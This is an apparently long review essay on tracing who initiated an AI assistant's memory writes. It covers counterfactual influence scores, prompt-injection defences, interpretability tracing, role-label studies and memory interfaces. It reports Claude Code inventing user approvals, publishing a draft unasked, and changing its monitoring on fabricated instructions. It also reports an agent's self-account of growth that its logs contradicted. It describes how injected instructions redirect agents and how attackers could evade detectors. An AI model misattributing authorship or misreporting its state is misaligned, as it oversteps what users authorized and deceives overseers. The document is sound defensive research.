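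With two small open models, 32 reruns were enough for the method to match or beat the alternatives tested, including estimating influence from the model's attention. In tests with planted instructions, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method identifies the input that caused a statement, whether or not that input supports it, so it should find even a sentence that the model misread. For the Berlin entry, it should identify "I'm moving to Berlin".

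Its weakness is that a linear model has no term for joint effects. A linear model fitted to the four Berlin rates, on the log-odds scale that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, would predict 0.21 for the remark alone, about twice the true rate. The weights would still show that both inputs matter.

Most later work concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Zhu and colleagues' defence reruns the agent with the user's task hidden and the results of its earlier tool calls still in place. If the agent still makes much the same tool call, the call did not depend on the user's task, and the defence stops the run. For agents running on GPT-4o, this reduced the average success rate of attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%.

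In all nine of the false alarms with GPT-4o, the user had told the agent to follow instructions kept somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks. They are also the most interesting result for attribution, because outside text determined the action and the user had asked for it. The same would be true of a memory write if the user said, "Save everything in my landlord's email."

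Kim and colleagues score the influence of each part of the input on a proposed tool call:

influence = log P(call with the full input) − log P(call with that part removed)

The defence activates when a piece of outside text has more influence than the user's request. In a test where a second model kept adapting the attacks to the conversation, the defence lowered the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%. The probabilities in the formula are unavailable for many commercial models, so a smaller open model calculates them instead. That works for detecting attacks, but the smaller model may differ considerably from the commercial one in what it saves.

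On the invented Berlin rates, the formula gives 3.4 for the remark and 2.2 for the instruction. This makes the remark about 1.5 times as influential as the instruction, compared with about 1.2 times using Shapley values. The formula also removes only one part at a time, so it can understate a part's influence when another part would have caused the same change. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread malicious content over several passages so that none scores highly.

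He et al. keep the outside text but reword its commands as statements, so its facts remain. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." If the agent made a call after reading the original text but doesn't make it after reading the reworded version, the defence blocks the call. No attack from a fixed set succeeded against any of the four models tested, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The defence requires roughly twice the usual processing.

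This kind of rewriting would be useful for memory. If a web page contains "the user would like you to remember this", an engineer could turn the sentence into a neutral description and rerun the model. If the model then saved the information much less often, that would mean it had acted on the request on the page and not just on the information.

### Influence and permission

An influence score could still mislead someone deciding who had asked for an action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 matched cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In their running example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user supplies the account number, and in the other a banking tool returns the same number. The user has authorised the same transfer both times.

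They rebuilt the score from Kim and colleagues' published description and calculated it with two open models, Llama and Gemma. Getting the number from the tool made the transfer look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. A transfer to somebody the user had not chosen looked even more like an attack, but only by a further 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. A cut-off that allowed every authorised action in the test would have caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

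Ahad and colleagues also tested the defence from He and colleagues on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a separate trial on 14 complete tasks with conflicting outside text, it reduced the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. A causal test can apparently help prevent unauthorised outcomes even if it can't reliably tell whether an action was authorised.

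A memory log would have the same problem. If software used influence scores to record who initiated each write, it would tend to mislabel requested writes whose content came from somewhere else, such as the address in the landlord's email.

A different experiment can test whether a statement's source affects what a model does at all. Liao and colleagues kept a statement fixed and changed only a marker showing whether it came from a trusted source. The marker changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct action. Marking a competing statement as untrusted reduced its influence but didn't remove it, since it still weakened the models' support for the right answer about half as much as a trusted one did. An engineer could present "the user lives in Berlin" once as the nurse's message and once as text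 from a web page, and compare how often the model saves it.

### Counterfactual tests in memory research

None of these studies tests what caused a memory write. Researchers have applied counterfactual tests to memory, but to measure the effects of memories already proposed or stored. *MemAudit* (2026) removes stored memories one at a time and reruns the agent to find which ones led to a harmful action. *ConMem* (2026) tries out a proposed memory on several later questions and stores it if it improves the answers more than it harms them. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) varies which memories an agent retrieves to estimate how useful each one is.

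Two tools for investigating agents' failures would be easier to adapt. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with slightly edited versions, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any replacement leads to success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model generate the step again and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, using a Shapley calculation for steps that interact. Either tool could be adapted to explain a memory write instead of a failure.

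Speed is less of an obstacle here than in security. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for spotting harmful changes in an agent's memory as they happen, notes that earlier causal methods run offline or after the event, which is too late to stop an attack. *ExpGuard* (2026) avoids this delay by running its replays in advance and using the results to make quick decisions later. The nurse asks about her entry weeks after the write, so an answer the next day would do. The company must also still have the exact input and the same version of the model, which is a harder requirement to meet.

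### Tracing the model's internal computation

Someone with access to a model's weights can also intervene inside the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the memory system Mem0, mainly with open Qwen 3 models of four sizes. It studies three steps separately: extracting a fact from a conversation; deciding whether to add, update or delete a memory or make no change; and answering a question from memory.

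For each step, the researchers looked for *features*, internal patterns of activity that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. They switched off the ten most important features and compared the effect with switching off ten random ones in the same layers. When an 8-billion-parameter model extracted a fact from "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", its computation first represented the subject, then the particular words and finally a general category.

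In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, switching off the features for managing memories changed the probability of the model's choice by 0.26 more than switching off random features. For the features that extract facts, the difference was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, both differences were large (0.42 and 0.70). Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can direct memories to be added or replaced before they can reliably work out what the facts are. In one of their examples, the smallest model overwrites a fact about the user's car with an unrelated one about liking hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter model leaves the car fact unchanged.

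They also used these patterns to identify which step had caused a wrong answer, and were right 76.2% of the time. A language model that read a record of the run was right 73.1% of the time, so the advantage over ordinary debugging is still small.

A counterfactual test that removes the nurse's remark shows that it mattered, but not how "moving to" became "lives in". Tracing could show where that change happened. If the features for extraction already represented her as a resident, the fault would be in the extraction step. If they represented a planned move, the engineer would look at a later step, such as an update to an existing entry.

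Tracing would not identify the initiator, though. Mem0 extracts facts by a fixed rule, so there is no unprompted decision to trace. In a chat assistant, an engineer would probably trace the tool call back to specific words in both the remark and the standing instruction, which are the same joint causes in finer detail. The method used by Mao and colleagues also holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Attention determines which earlier words a model draws on, so the method can follow information from the nurse's remark but cannot explain why the model drew on the remark rather than an address in a contract. Tracing also requires the model's weights, which only OpenAI has for ChatGPT and only Anthropic has for Claude.

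## Whether a model can tell who changed its state

Any user can ask the assistant who changed its state, but few can open a log and almost none can trace the model's computation. Suppose the nurse asks who put "nurse in Berlin" into the assistant's memory. The model could answer correctly by reading a label that the application placed in its input, such as a note that a nightly job merged two entries. In principle, it could also recognise that it wrote the entry itself, from something that writing it left behind in the model's internal state.

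A model cannot recognize from within who wrote most old memories. Its weights stay fixed while people chat, so saving an entry does not change them. Its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, depend on the text in the current context window. If the model saved "lives in Berlin" in March and the nurse asks about it in April, the model computes new activations from whatever the application supplies in April, which may not include the rental chat. Recognition is even less likely for changes made by the nightly job, which runs separately and may use a different model. Recognition could therefore help only while the conversation that led to the write is still in the context window, and after that the model depends on labels.

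### What the model receives

A chat model receives one sequence of text. The application divides it into messages and marks each with a *role*: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and usually "tool" for the results of tool calls. If the model saves an entry during a chat, its tool call and the application's reply remain earlier in the sequence, so the model can answer "did you save that?" by reading the conversation.

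The model may lose its reasons for the write sooner. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and some applications remove that reasoning when the user's next message arrives. Young quotes OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation on this in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* and in later notes on the same page. According to OpenAI's documentation, input and output carry over from each step while reasoning is discarded. According to Anthropic's, earlier Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models lose the reasoning from previous turns, while Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions keep it by default. Young's quick trials, which Young does not consider rigorous, suggested that Claude Code drops the reasoning even with later models. Once the reasoning is gone, a model asked "why did you save that?" one message after the write has to infer a reason from the visible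 conversation, much as an outsider would.

In a later chat, the application may supply memory inside a system message or a tool result. The message's role then shows how the text reached the model, but not who wrote it. The same system message can contain "Works in Potsdam", which the nurse typed in settings, and "nurse in Berlin", which a job assembled. Unless the application labels each entry, the wording is the only possible clue to its source.

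### A notice that a file has changed

Some applications also inform the model about changes from outside the conversation. While Claude Code runs, people and programs can edit the files it works with, including those that hold its lasting instructions and notes. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, version 2.1.124 added a reminder for cases where a user or a *linter* (a program that checks code and often reformats it) edited a file during a session and the record of the edit did not fit into the available space. The reminder is that the file changed and that the model should read it again if it needs the current text. This is a third-party account, and Anthropic's exact wording may differ.

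A label such as "changed by the user or a linter" does not specify whether the change was user-triggered, as when the user edits the file, or system-triggered, as when a linter reformats it under a fixed rule. The label also omits some causes. Developers often set a linter to run whenever a file is saved, so Claude's own save can lead to a change that the model is then notified of. An edit by another agent or a file-syncing program would fit neither description. Software that finds changes by comparing the file with the version the model last read can detect only that the two differ.

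The reminder is good enough to stop the model from working with old text or undoing somebody's edit. But if a user later asks "did I change this line?", the model has two candidates for who changed it and no evidence for either. As in a log, the application should give a cause only when it has one and otherwise mark the cause as unknown. The notice also has the wrong role attached if the application inserts it into a user message.

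### Whether models can read a role label

A correct label is useful only if the model can read it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They placed each of 150 short, neutral descriptions in three conversations, once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message. The words were identical, so any difference in the model's processing or answers came from the role.

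To find out whether a model marks its own messages internally, they compared distances between its internal states:

R = D(user, system) ÷ average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

Here D is the distance between the states for the same text in two roles. A small R means the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the bare words for the three roles were almost equally far apart at the start, with an R of 0.98. After the first of 64 layers, R for the message text was 0.26, so the user and system versions were about a quarter as far from each other as from the assistant version. Li and colleagues call this separation a *self-index*. They say a model has one if, in at least one layer beyond the first third, the assistant version stands out most clearly of the three for at least 80% of the 75 held-out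 texts.

Thirteen models had a self-index, but only seven of them could tell their own messages from the rest when asked who had written the message. No model without a self-index could. The threshold for passing was low, since a model had to answer "you" only 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B far exceeded it, answering "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. In a more natural arrangement, where the message answered a user's request, five of 17 models passed.

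So most of these models could not report who wrote a message even when the correct role was in their input. Success had no visible relation to scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, so a more capable model may not be better at this. The sample included two open models from OpenAI, which both passed the main test, but none of the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

Small formatting choices could also change the result. Qwen's usual format puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left out that block, the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 in the mode without reasoning. A developer could therefore make the model worse at identifying old messages just by changing how the application formats them.

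Li and colleagues then edited the mark. In six models, one of them in two modes, they replaced a few components of the internal states for the model's own message with the corresponding components for the same text as a user message. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The reverse edit made every model more likely to claim a user's message, with an effect ranging from 9% to 126% of the original gap. The edits also changed which player's part the model took in a number-guessing game that didn't involve any question about authorship. Confusion about roles can therefore affect what a model does next as well as its account of what happened.

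The models had not written the texts, so the test measures whether they can read role labels. A model passes by answering "you" about a description that the researchers wrote and filed under the assistant's role. If an application filed the nurse's correction under that role by mistake, a model that does well on this test would probably claim the correction as its own.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its role tag. This is compatible with the results from Li and colleagues, who kept the style constant. The finding suggests that a model could mistake a memory entry worded "I live in Berlin" for the nurse's own statement, even if a job wrote the entry and the application labelled it correctly.

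### Assistants that took other text for the user's

Users of Claude have reported mistakes of this kind in ordinary work. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude found five, wrote a message saying that they were all intentional and asking for the draft to be deployed, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about the message, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, Claude asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for flights, then answered as if it were the user, saying that the results were enough.

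Dwyer collected more cases three months later, in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). In one, Claude wrote "tear down the H100 too", meaning a machine with an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Young saw Claude Code invent messages from the human while it monitored training runs in a loop. Some of these messages asked Claude to change how it monitored the runs, and it did.

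One case in the replies to Young's post involves stored state. Claude asked whether it should update CLAUDE.md, the file that developers reserve for people's own instructions. It then wrote a reply in the user's name that agreed to the update and specified a new default for future work. The user interrupted before anything was saved. If the change had been saved, it would have looked as though the user had triggered it, even though the model initiated it.

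When that user objected, Claude agreed that the message was not the user's. This is weak evidence that Claude could tell this itself, because a model that tends to accept corrections might have agreed just as readily with a user who had typed the message and forgotten it.

Text from tools can cause the same confusion. In *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it information*, a post on the feedback forum of the search company Kagi, a user complains that Claude kept treating its own web search results as something the user was showing it. An assistant that made this mistake while saving a memory would record a web page's claim as the user's statement.

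People posted these anecdotes because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often such mistakes happen. But they show that an assistant can wrongly insist that the user gave an order, even while the conversation is still in its context.

The cause is disputed. Dwyer at first thought the application was storing the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. Readers then reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, which makes a bug in one application a less likely explanation. Some noticed it mostly in conversations near the limit of the context window. In any single case, an engineer could check which role the application assigned to the disputed message when storing it.

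The answer matters for the log proposed earlier, in which the model cites the message it took for a request. If the model wrote the invented approval and the application stored it as assistant text, the application can reject it because no person sent it. But if the application stored the text under the user's role, it will accept the approval and log a request nobody made. It would be safer for the application to accept a message as the user's only if it arrived through the user's logged-in connection, whatever its role in the model's input.

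### Recognising an act from within

A model might have better evidence than labels while the original conversation is still in its context window. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models can report on their own internal states. Using a method called *concept injection*, Lindsey took the pattern of activations that a word such as "bread" produces, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated task, and checked whether the model's answers about itself changed in the right way.

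In the best-known experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then identify it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

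A positive report from Opus 4.1 was therefore informative in this setting, but a denial was very weak evidence against an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and every failed trial counts as a denial, the chance of an injection after a denial is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.50), or 44%, only slightly below the 50% before asking the model.

Another experiment tested authorship more directly. Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with a random word. This used *prefilling*, which lets developers write part of the assistant's message themselves. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the models had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. They typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

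Lindsey then repeated the exchange with the concept of the forced word injected into the activations for the sentence before the reply. This made the model more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the right word after the forced reply had no similar effect. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest shifts of the nine production models tested. The 20% figure comes from the task of noticing injected thoughts and does not measure the size of these shifts.

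This is good evidence that the models' answers drew on their earlier internal states, since the visible text was the same with and without the injection. It is also evidence that the mechanism can produce a false claim of authorship, because the models accepted words they had not chosen as their own and made up explanations for why those words had come to mind.

A more basic limit is that the check can expose a word that is out of place, but not a plausible word that someone else wrote, because it compares each word with what the model was about to say. The model would be likely to save "Lives in Berlin" after the nurse's remark, so if a developer had prefilled that write, the model would probably have accepted it as its own. A nightly job that uses the same model would also tend to produce entries that fit the model's habits.

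Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that models usually fail, and that injection is unlike anything a model encounters in normal use. The newest model in the experiments, Opus 4.1, came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for Anthropic's current models.

Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspective if it is accurate, if it would change when the internal state changed, if that influence does not pass through the model's earlier output, and if the model has in some way represented the fact about itself before stating it. An answer the model reads from a log cannot meet these conditions, because its source is text. The nurse doesn't need an introspective answer, because the log records what happened to her entry.

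### Self-reports compared with records

A companion agent called Lita shows how much an assistant's account of its memory can differ from what its software did. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built Lita and ran it for about a month on the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. They then compared its self-description with users' opinions, the write logs and the source code. Their paper, *Where the Evidence Lives*, classifies each claim an agent makes about itself as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

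Besides facts about each user, Lita kept a model of the user's habits and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. In both of these layers, each entry started with a confidence of 0.3, and each new observation that matched it was supposed to add 0.1. But the software split text into words at the spaces, and Lita's Japanese entries had none, so the matching test never worked and no entry in either layer gained confidence. The store of user habits discarded 73.6% of its observations.

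Lita's account of itself nevertheless described growth. Only one of the nine users agreed with a statement drawn from that account, that Lita felt itself "changing and growing through conversations with everyone". The users were less able to judge the layer meant to learn their habits. They rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although the process behind it had failed from the start. Nine colleagues of the builders are too few for the ratings to generalize well. The statements were also condensed from Lita's notes by Claude Opus 4.6 and one of the researchers.

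That researcher had checked the statements against the contents of Lita's memory four months before the audit found the fault. The contents matched the statements because Lita had written notes about changing. Only the write logs and the code showed that the process for building on those notes had never run. The contents of a memory are equally poor evidence for an assistant's account of where an entry came from.

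A shopping assistant allows a cleaner measurement because the correct answers can be derived from its event log by fixed rules. *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026) replayed 90 real shopping sessions and asked four models after each event whether the cart was empty and whether checkout had started. The table gives the range of results across the three conditions tested.

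| What the model had | Share of questions answered | Correct, when it answered | Unsupported claims, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the session | 62–99% | 86.2–96.6% | 2.4–8.5% |
| A summary, with encouragement to answer "unknown" | 15–27% | 91.9–99.3% | 0.7–8.1% |
| A summary and the state computed from the log | 84–99% | 99.5–100% | 0–0.4% |

Allowing the models to decline made them much less useful and did not always make them more accurate. Kimi answered 27% of the questions instead of 99%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 93.5% to 91.9%. Supplying the state from the log helped all four models. Carvalho and colleagues work for or with Rezolve AI, a company in this business, and their questions concern the shopper's progress, which is simpler than the origin of a memory. The comparison is still the right one for attribution, because a model almost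 always repeats the record correctly when it is in the input but makes errors a user would notice when it has to infer it.

In a further test, 42 people read short shopping scenarios with either an unverified or a verified answer. Overall, they trusted the verified answers more and judged them correct more often. But when the unverified answer was an accurate summary except for a false claim that checkout had started, 71% judged it correct, while only 29% judged the verified answer correct. The nurse could just as easily miss a false "you asked me to save this" in an otherwise accurate account of her saved memories.

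A related problem with coding agents is telling whether a memory affected the answer. In interviews for Zhang, Li and colleagues' *MemoSync* (2026), 11 of 12 developers could not confirm which of their stored rules an agent had followed. In MemoSync, the agent reports which memories it uses, and the developer can separately audit whether the finished code complies with them. The report and the audit can conflict, since an agent may list a rule that its code breaks. Even when they match, the rule may have had no influence on the code, which only a counterfactual test would reveal.

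### Training the model or repeating the log

Some findings suggest that training could make self-reports reliable. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then state those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Lindsey's own results also suggest that training helps, since none of the models tested before the later stages of training detected injected thoughts better than chance, but some of the finished models did.

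But the weights in that experiment were a lasting tendency stored in the model itself, while the start of a particular write was a single event that changed nothing in the model. Training could make a model good at stating what it usually saves, but only a record can show whether the nurse typed "remember this" one afternoon in March.

Training could still help a model read labels on memories correctly, keep its own text apart from the user's, and report a memory's source as unknown when its label is missing. Li and colleagues found the self-index in Qwen3.8-27B but not in two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture, so something in the training probably produced it. They suspect it came from practice on tasks where a model must keep its own records apart from everything else, and they propose testing this on versions of the model from before and after such training.

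Such training would depend on logs, because a developer needs to know who started a write to reward accurate answers about it. Without logs, the people or models grading the answers could judge only whether they sound right, and the model would learn to give convincing accounts of its memory whether or not they were accurate.

The opposite policy, letting the assistant only repeat the log, is the better default for questions about who started a write, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the model itself judged which message requested the write, repeating that log entry later makes the judgement sound like an independent fact, unless the assistant also links to the message. Second, the log doesn't record why the model saved something unasked. Forbidding any answer to that question seems too strict, since the model can often point to a remark that plausibly prompted the write, and the user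 may recognise it at once. The assistant should word such an answer as a guess about the cause.

The application can enforce much of this by checking statements about who made a change before the answer reaches the user. It can compare them with the log, as Carvalho and colleagues propose for carts and orders, and correct any that conflict. The assistant could then state as fact that the scheduled merge produced "nurse in Berlin". If it adds that the wording came from treating her new home as her place of work, it should say "probably", because nobody has rerun the merge to check.

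## Showing users the origin of a memory or only its contents

The nurse objects to "nurse in Berlin" because it is wrong. Once she corrects it, she will get better answers, even if she never learns that a nightly job merged two entries. A company could therefore focus on keeping memory accurate and easy to correct, and leave the history of each entry in a log that only engineers read.

### The case for contents first

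OpenAI built background synthesis because entries go stale, some turn out to be incorrect, and a list of notes does not scale to hundreds of millions of people over several years. One of its examples shows that knowing an entry's origin does little to identify stale entries. A user back home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore with the old memory, but restaurants near the user's home with the updated one. The old entry was out of date even though it came from the user.

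OpenAI used three tests to compare the 2026 system with the two earlier versions of memory for paying users. The first tested recall with prompts that require a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and gave credit for answers that used the fact correctly. The second checked whether answers followed preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third used prompts whose right answer changes over time. OpenAI, which designed and ran the tests itself, reports that the new system did better at recalling facts and applying preferences, and calls the gain on the time-dependent prompts substantial.

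A history of each entry would also be repetitive. In the donated ChatGPT accounts, explicit requests preceded fewer than one in twenty saved memories, so nearly every entry would have the same note, "saved automatically". When a job assembles a sentence from dozens of chats, the list of sources could be longer than the whole summary. Few people would read the history. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers before designing MemoSync. Of these, 11 rarely looked at individual memory entries and 10 checked memory only when results went wrong.

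Users can also catch mistakes without opening a settings page if the assistant mentions what it remembers. In OpenAI's camera example, the answer begins by naming the user's camera, underwater housing and flashes, so a user who had sold the camera would notice at once that the memory was out of date.

This is a good case for synthesis and readable summaries, but a weaker one for hiding origins. OpenAI's tests compare ways of building memory, not ways of displaying it, and the same memory would presumably produce the same answers if each sentence in the summary linked to its history. As OpenAI describes them, the tests also reward correct use of true facts, so an assistant could do well even if it also remembered false ones. For example, an assistant that remembers "nurse in Berlin" could correctly answer questions about the nurse's occupation and home city without anyone noticing that it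 has her workplace wrong.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows that a memory's contents may not reveal its origin. ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore for a user whom OpenAI describes as liking wildlife photography, hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. It steers the user away from food halls "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have said that in an earlier chat, or a model may have inferred it from a remark about crowded bars. The user may want to correct an inference, but the wording doesn't show whether it is one.

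### What ChatGPT and Claude show

Neither product has a general display of who started a write. The table covers the main features that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their help pages.

| Feature | What the user gets | Reveals the content source? | Reveals the initiator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: memory summary | An overview of what ChatGPT may use | No | No |
| ChatGPT: Sources | Items that contributed to an answer | Partly | Only for custom instructions |
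| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Fewer references to a topic | No | No |
| ChatGPT: version history | Earlier text of saved memories, on some plans | Only the earlier text | No, as far as OpenAI describes it |
| Claude: topics | The stored text, which the user can edit or delete | No | No |
| Claude: citations | Links to earlier chats that an answer refers to | Yes, for that answer | No |
| Claude: sensitive-topic notice | A notice when Claude saves something on such a topic | Yes, because of its timing | Only by inference |

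ChatGPT's summary does not even show all the contents. According to OpenAI, it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A user who wants more detail can ask the model, but its answer is a self-report and has the same problems as other self-reports.

Sources comes closest to showing origin. The user can open a listed chat, file or email and mark it as relevant or not relevant. But the list shows what contributed to an answer, so if it contains a saved memory, the nurse sees only that memory again and not the chat it came from. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so a chat missing from it may still have influenced the answer. Custom instructions are the exception in the table. Users write these themselves, so a custom instruction in the list also shows who started the write.

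Claude's citations have a similar limit. Anthropic says they appear in answers that refer to previous conversations, but it doesn't mention a link from a stored topic to the chat that produced it. It also doesn't mention any mark in the list of topics to show which entries were requested.

The sensitive-topic notice is the most informative of these features, even though it doesn't show who initiated the save. Once a user has allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves one. The conversation is still on the screen, and the user knows whether she has just asked for anything to be saved. Claude does not save sensitive items on older versions of the phone app, which cannot show the notice. Making the save depend on the notice protects users more than showing notices that sometimes fail to appear, as Zaman and Hoque found ChatGPT's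 do.

Organisations that use Claude cannot tell from their own records who changed a memory. Anthropic logs when an owner switches memory on or off for everyone, but not when a member edits an individual memory. Owners also cannot read members' memories, and a detailed history in the organisation's log could weaken that privacy. For example, a line such as "member deleted an entry about a health condition" would reveal health information about the member. It is safer to show the history on the user's own memory page.

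### Reviewing a change before it takes effect

Researchers have mostly tested a different way to give users control, by showing them a change before it enters memory. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, built an interface for updating lists of facts and rules, including the kind of memory list that ChatGPT keeps. The user types new information and can press "Check for Conflicts". The software then highlights existing entries that may contradict it, in red for a direct conflict and pink for an ambiguous one, and gives a reason for each. The user can also let the software propose new wording, then accept, edit or revert each proposal.

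Twelve people tried the interface and ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which users revise a document by chatting with the model. They worked with two lists of 30 items, one describing a video game set on Mars and the other a financial adviser's memory of a fictional student. They had to integrate three new facts into each list without changing unrelated entries.

Nine of the 12 participants said the new interface gave them more control. Half of the participants always looked for conflicts before changing anything. On average, they made 4 individual edits per task, compared with 0.65 in Canvas, and took 5 minutes 41 seconds instead of 4 minutes 7 seconds. Their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration did not differ significantly, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The comparison also favours the new interface in one respect, because Canvas is a general editor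 without a structured list of memories.

The highlighting affected what people read. Five participants skipped parts of the list that the software had not flagged. In Canvas, there were 18 cases where the model failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of them the participant accepted the result without checking further. Vaithilingam and colleagues had anticipated this after early trials, and set their software to flag too much rather than too little.

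A check for conflicts would help with one of the nurse's two problems. When she adds that she works in Potsdam, the software should flag "nurse in Berlin" and any similar entry. But it would probably have allowed the original merge, because "lives in Berlin" and "works as a nurse" do not contradict each other. The merged entry wrongly suggested that she works in Berlin. To see how that happened, she would need information about the entry's origin, with the old entries shown next to the new one. Vaithilingam and colleagues treat every entry as a plain fact and list provenance among the details their interface leaves out.

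MemoSync, the memory system for coding agents by Zhang and colleagues, shows developers some of a memory's origin. Before the agent starts a task, the developer reviews proposed new memories, memories from other projects that might be useful, and changes to existing entries that look outdated, duplicated or contradictory. Nothing enters long-term memory without approval. When the system adapts a memory from another project, the developer sees the original, a general principle drawn from it, and the new wording together. Each item also has a history of the conflicts, edits and rule violations that involved it.

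A similar display for the nightly merge would show the original memories, "lives in Berlin" and "works as a nurse", above the merged one, "nurse in Berlin". The user could then see that neither original lists Berlin as their workplace.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Over four sessions, each person built parts of two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars. A third used MemoSync. Another third had automatic memory, which they could view as a summary and change by asking the agent. The rest had an ordinary text file that both they and the agent could edit.

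| Average result | Shared file | Automatic memory with a summary | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the stored text matched what the participant wanted | 66% | 78% | 88% |
| How accurately participants judged what the agent had stored | 76% | 87% | 94% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 51% | 48% | 60% |
| Times a participant inspected memory | 9 | 7 | 70 |
| Times a participant approved or changed something | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25 |

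The two baselines provide some of the best evidence for showing users a memory's contents first. People with the shared file could read every word of the agent's memory, yet they had a less accurate idea of what was in it than people who saw only a summary. They apparently lost track of the file as it grew. Displaying the full history of every entry at once could make users lose track too.

The memory measures in the first two rows are less reliable than they look. After each session, a questionnaire listed the stored items and asked participants how completely they thought the agent remembered each one. Since the agent had stored all of them, anyone who gave every item the top mark would have scored 100%, and people who had just approved the items had good reason to give those marks. The questionnaire also left out anything a participant wanted the agent to remember but the agent had not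 stored.

The programming scores avoid this problem because they come from the finished software. But MemoSync already led in the first session, when there was little memory history to show. The extra review, the choice of memories for each step or the check of the finished work could explain the lead better than showing where memories came from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of individual features.

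Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for showing origin that does not depend on the scores. When an agent chooses which memories to show a developer, the developer's approval covers only part of the decision. If something goes wrong, the developer may get blamed for a choice that the agent had already narrowed. The researchers therefore want interfaces to distinguish the agent's decisions from the developer's. For the nurse, an accurate entry would read "suggested by the assistant, approved by you", since "saved by you" would credit her with the assistant's idea.

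### A warning before the message goes out

The Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues built after their audit of ChatGPT's memories, intervenes earlier still. It predicts what an assistant could remember from a message and suggests wording that reveals less about the sender. For instance, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", so the user could ask the question without giving the assistant a personal fact to store.

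To predict memories, the researchers gave open models examples from five users, either as extra training or as samples in the prompt. Two of the researchers judged the best model's predictions highly similar to ChatGPT's real memories in 78% of cases with extra training and 84% with samples in the prompt. The researchers then tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged 94% of the reworded messages more private with the first method and all of them with the second. The researchers' own judgements were similar, and they found the answers still useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

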